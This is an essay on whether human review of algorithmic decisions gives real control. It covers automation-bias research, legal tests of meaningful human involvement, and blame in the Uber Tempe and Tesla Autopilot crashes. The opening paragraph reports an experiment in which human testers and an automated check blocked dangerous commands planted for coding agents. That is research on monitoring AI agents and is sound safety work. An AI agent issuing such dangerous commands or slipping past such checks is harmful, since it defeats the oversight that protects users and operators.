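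In the Anthropic experiment with current coding agents, the testers refused 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89.0 per cent. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent. Adding the testers under this arrangement can't reduce the number of dangerous commands caught, because they can't release a command that the check has blocked. It can still waste time and hold up safe commands, which these figures don't measure.

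Medicine often lacks a figure for how well software performs alone because the software can't do the whole job. The software in the colonoscopy trials can't perform an examination, so those trials can show at most that doctors do better with it than without it. They provide little evidence about a hospital where software reads scans and a doctor is asked to approve the results.

### What the successful cases have in common

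The evidence most consistently suggests that human review can improve decisions when reviewers have information the algorithm lacks. The Allegheny workers had the call and the original records, the child-protection teams knew what had recently changed in a family, and the best bail judges used facts that were not in the score well. The Mechanical Turk participants had no useful information of their own. But extra information isn't enough, because most of the bail judges had it too and used it badly.

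Relative accuracy mattered most in the 2024 review. It probably overlaps with the other condition, having extra information, because a person may be more accurate than the system in just the cases where she has that information.

The type of task also matters. In the 2024 review, people and AI together did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most reviewers of machine decisions do. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, they seemed to do slightly better than that partner (g = 0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that combining people and AI hurts decisions because both partners make the whole decision. In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the job. That is a correlation across experiments, and the researchers who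 divided the work may also have chosen tasks that were easy to divide.

None of these studies varied review time alone. The child-protection teams had only minutes for each family and still did well, so review doesn't always need to be slow. They also worked in groups, with one person looking up records while another took notes, whereas the doctor signing a denial every 1.2 seconds worked alone.

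There is even less evidence on feedback. Bail judges may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but can never learn that a detained one would have behaved well, so they could easily learn the wrong lesson from experience. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Repetition alone is evidently not enough, and it is still unclear whether prompt, accurate feedback would be.

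Reviewers' general knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers worse by leading them to rely on AI too much.

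*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people from the US Military Academy had a more realistic view of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. It attributes this to their training in decision-making and AI. However, the academy selects its students carefully, so they may have differed from the public before any training. Both experiments also used imaginary situations, so no one's life depended on the answers.

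### Better decisions and control over them

All these results concern the quality of decisions, whereas control depends on whether a decision would change, for good reason, when the machine goes wrong. The bail judges had a good deal of control in the ordinary sense. They made the decisions and often rejected the tool's advice, but most of them made the results worse by the way they used this control.

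In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, gender bias fell when professionals used a fair AI, but they would have followed a discriminatory one just as readily. The improvement therefore came from the people who built the AI.

The Allegheny study comes closest to measuring control directly, because the fault changed families' scores but not their circumstances. Workers had considerable control over individual decisions and could correct a wrong score. But they apparently didn't discover the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say that showing them the tool's inputs might have led them to detect it.

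We can learn little about this from an average taken while a system works normally. Suppose a botched update cuts the welfare software's accuracy from 99 per cent to 80 per cent, while the caseworker's accuracy and habits of overriding stay the same as in the earlier example.

| Correct decisions in 1,000 claims | Software working (99%) | Software broken (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 990 | 800 |
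| Caseworker overrides selectively | 975 | 880 |

When the software is working normally, her review leads to 15 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000, and during the failure it leads to 80 more. If nobody else notices the failure, her review does more good than harm only if the software is broken for more than about 16 per cent of the time, or eight weeks a year. If the update were so bad that accuracy fell to 20 per cent, her review would lead to 380 more correct decisions in every 1,000, and two weeks a year would be enough.

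An office could reasonably accept this loss of accuracy in exchange for protection if the software fails. It could also look for protection that involves a smaller loss, such as testing the software after every update. But the calculation assumes that the caseworker will still catch 60 per cent of the errors she can recognise when the failure comes. If she has got used to approving everything after months of almost perfect software, the office will have neither the extra accuracy nor the protection.

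## How the law tells real human involvement from token involvement

Many laws let a machine help with a decision but restrict what it may decide alone. If a welfare office refuses a claim and the claimant challenges the refusal, a court may therefore have to determine whether a person really made the decision. Researchers can compare thousands of decisions to find out whether human review improves them, whereas a court has to judge the single decision that the claimant is challenging.

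To compare the legal tests, suppose the caseworker has a fixed routine. The software sends her 400 claims a day. She spends half a minute on each summary, 200 minutes in all, and opens the full file only if something looks odd. She opens 20 files a day, spends 14 minutes on each, and overrides the software in eight of them. She therefore accepts the software's output on 392 claims, or 98 per cent, without opening the file for 380 of them.

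As with the Polish clerks, the rate alone doesn't show how good her review is.

### Whose decision is it?

In common-law countries, when a statute gives an official discretion, she normally has to exercise it herself. An English court applied this rule in 1970, in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*. The housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on a farm because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister, though he had signed the decision, had in effect let his colleague make it.

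The Federal Court of Australia decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with both men and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said that the office would accept $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano sent it without reading it. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time, but the tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest.

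All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them found that there had been no decision about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) summarises their view that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective sign of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but nobody had reached it. Celantano had even wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much interest.

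Justice Kerr dissented because Celantano had the authority to decide, was doing his ordinary job, and had sent something that anyone would take for a decision. In his view, if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing mistake, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also thought that the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Some Australian statutes provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own.

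In this case, the majority's requirement of thought helped the agency and hurt the citizen, even though it might appeal to people who want humans to take decisions seriously. It could do the same in the welfare office. If approving an unopened file involves no mental process, the grants among the caseworker's 380 unread approvals may not be decisions either, and the office could try to take the money back. The majority thought such cases would be rare, partly because someone would need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion, but an office that logs which files its staff open would collect that evidence every day.

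A court could distinguish her from Celantano, though. He reached no conclusion about the interest, whereas she looked at a summary, saw nothing odd, and chose to accept the software's answer. Under the philosophical theory of guidance control, a person who chooses to settle a matter by tossing a coin owns the result, so all 400 decisions would be hers. But *Lavender* shows that a decision can be hers in this sense and still be unlawful, because the law gave the choice to her and she passed it to something else.

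### "Solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

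In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". By that standard, the welfare office could not avoid the rule by having just anyone click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

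The caseworker has the authority and, after twenty years, the competence. She considers the relevant data in the 20 files she opens, so those decisions are not solely automated. Most of the other 380 decisions probably are. There may be exceptions, such as a claimant whose income is plainly twice the limit, because the summary may contain everything she needs. But each claimant holds the right separately, so the office can't defend a refusal in a file she never opened by pointing to the care she took with another claimant's file.

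The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind in April 2023, when it ruled in several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that specialised staff had investigated each case by hand. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber therefore had to prove that its staff had really contributed, which is sensible because drivers have no way of knowing what the staff did. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

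In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency replied that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a bad score.

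The ruling was partly meant to close a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, applicants could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The welfare office differs slightly because it runs the software itself. But if a court applied the same reasoning there, the caseworker's 98 per cent approval rate would matter because it is good evidence that the office draws strongly on the software. Her approvals could count as evidence that the software decides even if she were right to rely on it.

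This is fairer than it sounds, because the ruling applies the claimant's safeguards at the point where the outcome is actually decided. It might even give the caseworker a larger role. Suppose the office admitted that its decisions were automated, relied on a statute that allowed this, and offered human review on request. If 5 per cent of claimants asked for it, the rate at which Cigna expected patients to appeal, she would have 20 cases a day and 24 minutes for each. But many people with good cases never ask for review.

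The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes to a similar view from practice in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendations. Its example is the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program. The EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is deciding when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, though it doesn't offer this as an interpretation of the law. In 2026 it issued a checklist on human intervention for EU institutions, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends to companies.

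Article 22 may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that they may automate a decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that member states had removed these changes from an early compromise text. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on the wider proposal. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing wording still applies.

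### Britain and California define involvement

The UK has put the regulators' idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

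Much as under Article 22, the caseworker is meaningfully involved in 20 decisions and probably not in most of the others. But this matters less under the British Act, which generally allows solely automated decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The office might prefer to treat the decisions as automated rather than pretend that she reads 400 files. It would then have to tell claimants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

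California's privacy agency defines human involvement more exactly in its rules on automated decisions, completed in 2025. A person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public welfare office, but a private landlord who handled applications as the caseworker does would fail the second requirement whenever she looked only at the software's summary.

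A California law of September 2026 concerns employers who leave firing decisions to AI alone. The effect of such a law depends on how it defines "alone", since an employer could otherwise avoid it by having a manager click "confirm". A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as personnel files, if an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone. This is a better requirement than "meaningful" review, because an outsider can check whether the reviewer obtained anything the software had not supplied.

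### The AI Act, duty by duty

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, regardless of who took a particular decision. These include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In proportion to the risk, the provider must make it possible for the overseer to do the following, here applied to the caseworker:

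- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies. She would need to know, for example, that it makes more mistakes about people with several jobs.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, which means knowing what a score of 0.83 does and does not imply.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Her eight overrides a day are some evidence that she can.
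- Intervene or stop the system.

The duty about automation bias is unusual because it puts a finding from psychology into legislation. It also requires little, since a provider could satisfy the wording with a training video and a warning on the screen. A supervisor can be aware of the bias and still have it, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. Experience doesn't seem to prevent it either. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

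Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, has a stricter rule. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For other systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to check each output.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the welfare office, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also make sure that the input data it controls are suitable, monitor the system, and keep the system's logs. Under Article 27, public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and describe how they will carry out human oversight.

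None of this explicitly requires the office to oversee the software. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis on the Polish legal website In Principle, calls this an essential defect. Read literally, Article 26 says only who should oversee a system if anyone does. The analysis rejects that reading, mainly because the instructions that the office must follow have to include oversight measures, and because the Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary for safety. The analysis has the better interpretation, since otherwise the provider would have to build controls that nobody had to use.

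These duties don't directly depend on the caseworker's approval rate or on how many files she opens. The office can give her a course, a manual and an override button, then argue that it complies while she approves 380 claims a day without reading them. A regulator could reply that half a minute per claim isn't "necessary support", or that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system at that speed. The law's wording allows these arguments, but they might not succeed.

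Regulators cannot yet enforce these duties either. The duties were due to apply to systems like the welfare office's from August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act as part of its Omnibus package of simplifications. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI changes were adopted on 29 June 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* explains that the duties were delayed because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late.

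The tests treat the same working day quite differently:

| Test | The 20 files she opens | The 380 files she does not open |
|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* majority | Decisions | Arguably not decisions, if she reached no conclusion of her own |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Not solely automated | Mostly solely automated |
| SCHUFA reasoning | The software's answer may be the decision, if the office draws strongly on it | The same |
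| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | Probably none in most cases |
| California's privacy rules, if they applied | Human involvement | None, if she looked only at the output |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The office may comply | The office may comply |

### Forty-one policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches. Twenty of the documents, all proposed or enacted legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials must keep their discretion. The most demanding require human involvement to be meaningful. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

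Green argues that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws. First, most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, and as a consequence, requiring oversight makes it look acceptable for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because everyone assumes a person will catch its mistakes. It also lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the person overseeing the algorithm.

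The first finding is broadly right about the bail judges and the laboratory participants, but it does not fit the child-protection teams, who used a risk score well and had information the score did not include. A legislature that followed this evidence would test whether the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. Of the tests above, the one in the vetoed California bill came closest to this.

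The second finding is harder to prove. Green can show that a policy allows an algorithm on condition that a human reviews its output, and that the review is often weak. But to show that the condition causes harm, Green would also need to know what the government would have done without it. It might have abandoned the software, or used it with no reviewer. Still, the condition can be dangerous even when officials act in good faith, because an official who reads "a caseworker makes the final decision" in a procurement file has one less reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

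Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, gives one reason legislators keep returning to human oversight despite the evidence. Law recognises only human actors, and sometimes relies on elaborate fictions to preserve that appearance, such as treating a corporation as a person. A human overseer fits the existing system of duties and appeals, so human oversight seems natural even where it doesn't work. Koulu also warned that once human oversight defines people's procedural rights, its feasibility becomes harder to question. A claimant may then argue for years about whether the caseworker's review was real, when the better complaint is that the office should not have bought the software.

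### The trap and the nine roles

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a common mistake behind such policies in *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article with the same title as the MIT study of companies. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that algorithms are bad at something people do well, such as handling unusual cases, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. But the combination creates its own problems. The person may slow the machine down without correcting it, and the machine may work too fast for the person to use the judgement they were added to provide.

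The EDPS illustrates the trap with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push its nose down. Boeing assumed the software would handle a structured task and the pilots would deal with anything subtler. But the pilots had too little training and information to override the software reliably in an emergency, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

Crootof and colleagues want legislators to say what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, and these differ a good deal in how much control the caseworker would need:

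| Role | What the human is there to do | Does the caseworker need control over the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias, or a poor fit with the situation | Yes |
| Resilience | Keep things going when the system fails | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable | She needs to know the real reasons |
| Dignitary | Make sure a person treats the claimant as a person | Not always |
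| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Yes, if blaming her is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody did something | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

The list answers part of the babysitter worry, because a supervisor who has no control can still be useful. Friction is the clearest example. Suppose the office has a backlog of 24,000 claims, and a faulty update is making the software refuse far too many. The software alone could send out every letter in an afternoon. If the caseworker has to click to send each one, only 400 go out a day, and the backlog takes 60 working days. When the first angry claimants reach the director after ten days, 20,000 letters are still waiting. Even if the caseworker hasn't caught a single error, she has given other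 people time to notice the problem.

Dignity is a less certain case. A claimant may feel better treated if she can explain to a person why her rent is late, even if the rules leave that person no choice about the outcome. But this requires the two to talk, and a caseworker who clicks on a summary in an office the claimant never sees does no more for her dignity than the software could. Falsely telling her that a human considered her case is arguably worse than telling her that nobody did.

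In terms of the same list, a person is a token when an organisation claims that she performs one role but equips her only for another. The caseworker in this example provides friction for 400 claims but can correct errors in only 20. An office that said so would be honest, and its critics could argue about whether that is enough. If the office tells a court that she corrects errors in all 400, it is claiming that she performs a role she cannot perform.

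### Thinking and its traces

In *Pintarich*, Celantano's testimony let the judges establish what he had been thinking. A note from his file also recorded that the tax should be paid "whilst we consider" the interest. Testimony like his will be unusual. Celantano helped his employer by admitting that he had made no decision, but in an Article 22 case the caseworker would harm hers by admitting that she had never opened the file.

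Courts and regulators mostly have to judge whether a reviewer thought about a case from how long the file was open, what she wrote, whether she obtained other evidence, and how often she disagreed with the system. All of this evidence can exist without real thought. A file can stay open while she does something else, and she can paste the same reasons into every refusal. An employer who knows that a court will count overrides can tell staff to make a few. Real thought may also leave little evidence, since someone with twenty years' experience can see in half a minute that a simple claim fails.

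*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the caseworker has an override button and attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether she rejects wrong answers, which is much closer to what matters. Even so, an experiment measures her behaviour over many cases, not in a particular one. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors in a test, a regulator learns something useful about the office's oversight under the AI Act, but a claimant who relies on Article 22 still doesn't know whether the caseworker thought about the claim.

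Courts can manage this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. The Amsterdam court made Uber show that its staff had really contributed, and the EDPS's presumption of automation would have a similar effect if a legislature adopted it. An organisation that had to prove human involvement would have a reason to keep good records, because it would lose without any. It could still win with good records of token reviews, but producing them takes some effort.

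*Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) considers whether courts could make judges responsible for overseeing high-risk software under the AI Act, with each judge deciding whether to follow, disregard or override each output. After examining judges' duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that the task is too big for them alone, even though they ought to be the easiest overseers to trust, because they have legal training and independence and usually have to give reasons. The research on sentencing and bail also found that judges' written reasons are not a reliable record of their thinking. A judge who simply follows a risk score can write a judgment that never mentions it, and an appeal court may have little else to read.

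## Who is to blame when the supervisor had no control

The caseworker may not deserve the blame for a wrong refusal, even if a court decides that she took part in it. Most people accept that someone is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, so a passenger isn't to blame for a plane's bad landing. Philosophers call this requirement the control condition.

Someone who gave up control earlier can still be to blame for what happens afterward. A driver who has fallen asleep can't steer, but we blame him if he set out knowing he was exhausted. A supervisor's helplessness when the machine fails excuses her only if she didn't cause it. A caseworker is excused if her manager gave her 400 files a day, but not if she had ten files and spent the day asleep.

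Sometimes nobody seems to meet the condition for blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine keeps learning while in use, he argued, neither may be able to predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame. He called this the responsibility gap.

At other times, people blame somebody who had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts blamed on human error. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve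 had stuck open, and no instrument showed the operators its position directly.

If a court clears the supervisor because she had no control, there may be nobody left to hold responsible. People who dislike that result then have a reason to blame her anyway.

### How much control the law requires

Moral blame depends most on control, and the law relaxes the requirement to different degrees:

- Moral blame depends on what this particular person could have known and done. A caseworker who did her honest best with 400 files isn't blameworthy for the errors she missed.
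- Criminal guilt for an accident usually requires that the defendant fell far below the care a reasonable person would take. She need not have intended any harm, but prosecutors must prove the failure beyond reasonable doubt.
- Civil liability for negligence also uses the standard of a reasonable person, but a smaller lapse is enough, and courts mostly ignore individual limits. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. An employer normally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself.
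- Professional duty can attach to a signature. A lawyer who files a document with a court answers for it, whoever drafted it.

It can be fair to make someone pay damages, especially if she is insured, even when it would be unfair to send her to prison.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with a driving system that Uber was developing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

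The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
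| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds off braking for a second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the driver during that second.

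Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, although Uber's rules forbade using a phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 170 feet to stop from about 45 mph, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the braking that police thought the road allowed. A driver who noticed Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time, and Vasquez would have had a clear view for at least 5.6 seconds. Vasquez had control and gave it up by choosing to watch something else.

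But Uber had removed most of the other protection. It switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

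The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its report in a lawsuit for damages.

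Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) says that civil liability fell on her too and that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form". This goes too far, because Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. But the settlement meant that no jury weighed Uber's decisions. The case against Vasquez was defensible, so she is an example of someone who had some control but took a larger share of the blame than it justified.

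### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the supervisor was a customer, George McGee. On 25 April 2019 he was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people.

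Tesla put all the blame on McGee, saying he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. McGee had already settled. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

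If $42.6 million was Tesla's 33 per cent share of the compensation, the full compensation was about $129 million. With punitive damages included, Tesla owed almost three-quarters of everything the jury awarded, although the jury thought the driver was mostly responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury's finding about the driver leaves the punitive award with no legal basis. That doesn't obviously follow, because punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and the plaintiffs complained that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. A driver can be both careless and misled, and he may be careless partly because he was misled.

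Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, backed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

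A civil jury can divide responsibility between a supervisor and a maker, while prosecutors in Tempe could only decide whether to charge each party. One jury's percentages don't set a rule for other cases, though, and the appeal court may reject them.

### The lawyer as a fuse

English lawyers have had a similar argument about human staff since *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*. In England and Wales, only authorised people may conduct litigation. A senior employee at a law firm, who had no practising certificate, had done much of the work on a case, supposedly under supervision. The High Court held that supervision did not amount to authorisation. But the Court of Appeal held that an unauthorised person may do such work on behalf of an authorised lawyer if the lawyer keeps responsibility for it and makes proper arrangements to direct, manage, supervise and control it. The court left the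 details to the regulators.

Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, suggests that if AI software chooses the next procedural step, drafts the document and triggers its filing, the lawyer named on the file may no longer be conducting the litigation. He compares her to a fuse, which absorbs the failure when the system is under strain but doesn't direct the current.

Courts have treated made-up citations in AI-written documents as the lawyer's professional failure. That seems right, because she can check in minutes whether a case exists, without understanding the software. It is harder to hold her responsible for a flawed strategy if she signs sixty documents a day and has no time to reconsider the thinking behind them.

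However, a lawyer can refuse to sign. Her signature assures the court that she stands behind the document. If she signs without looking at it, she is to blame for giving that assurance, even if a careful reading would have found nothing wrong. The same applies to the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches. They may have had no time to judge the claims, but they could control whether they said they had judged them.

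### The case for holding supervisors liable

There are reasons besides punishment to hold supervisors liable. Vasquez was paid specifically to watch the road, and other people relied on her to do it. A supervisor who might have to pay for a crash has a reason to put her phone away. Victims also need someone to sue, and they can identify the person at the controls much more easily than an engineer who set a braking limit two years earlier. If lack of control were a complete defence, supervisors might prefer not to know what their machines were doing.

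This is persuasive when care would have made a difference, as it probably would have in Tempe. But accepting a job doesn't make every part of it possible, especially if the employer described it misleadingly. A proper check takes ten minutes, so the caseworker can check only 48 of her 400 claims in an eight-hour day. If errors are spread evenly, she will miss 88 per cent of them however careful she is. The threat of liability can improve her decisions about those 48 claims, but it can't get the other 352 checked, and it may make her miserable or lead her to quit.

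Negligence law, applied properly, already recognises this. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, by which a person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Htin gives the example of a hospital whose AI finds tumours from patterns in pixels that no human can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking, so B is effectively infinite and she isn't negligent for failing to do so.

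If the doctor wasn't negligent, a harmed patient has no negligence claim against the doctor, and the employer's duty to pay for its employees' negligence doesn't apply. The employer can still be liable for its own decision to use the system that way. Victims are also better off suing a defendant who has money and could have prevented the harm.

### Does explaining a decision make blame harder to assign?

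To divide blame fairly, a court needs to know what each party contributed. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this is hardest to work out for the systems that are easiest to explain.

One classification sorts systems by how often the machine requests human input that can change its output. In "trivial monitoring" it never does, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. In "endpoint action" it requests such input once, at the end. In "involved interaction" it does so many times, and computes between requests. The idea comes from computability theory, which compares programs that can consult an outside source once with programs that can do so repeatedly.

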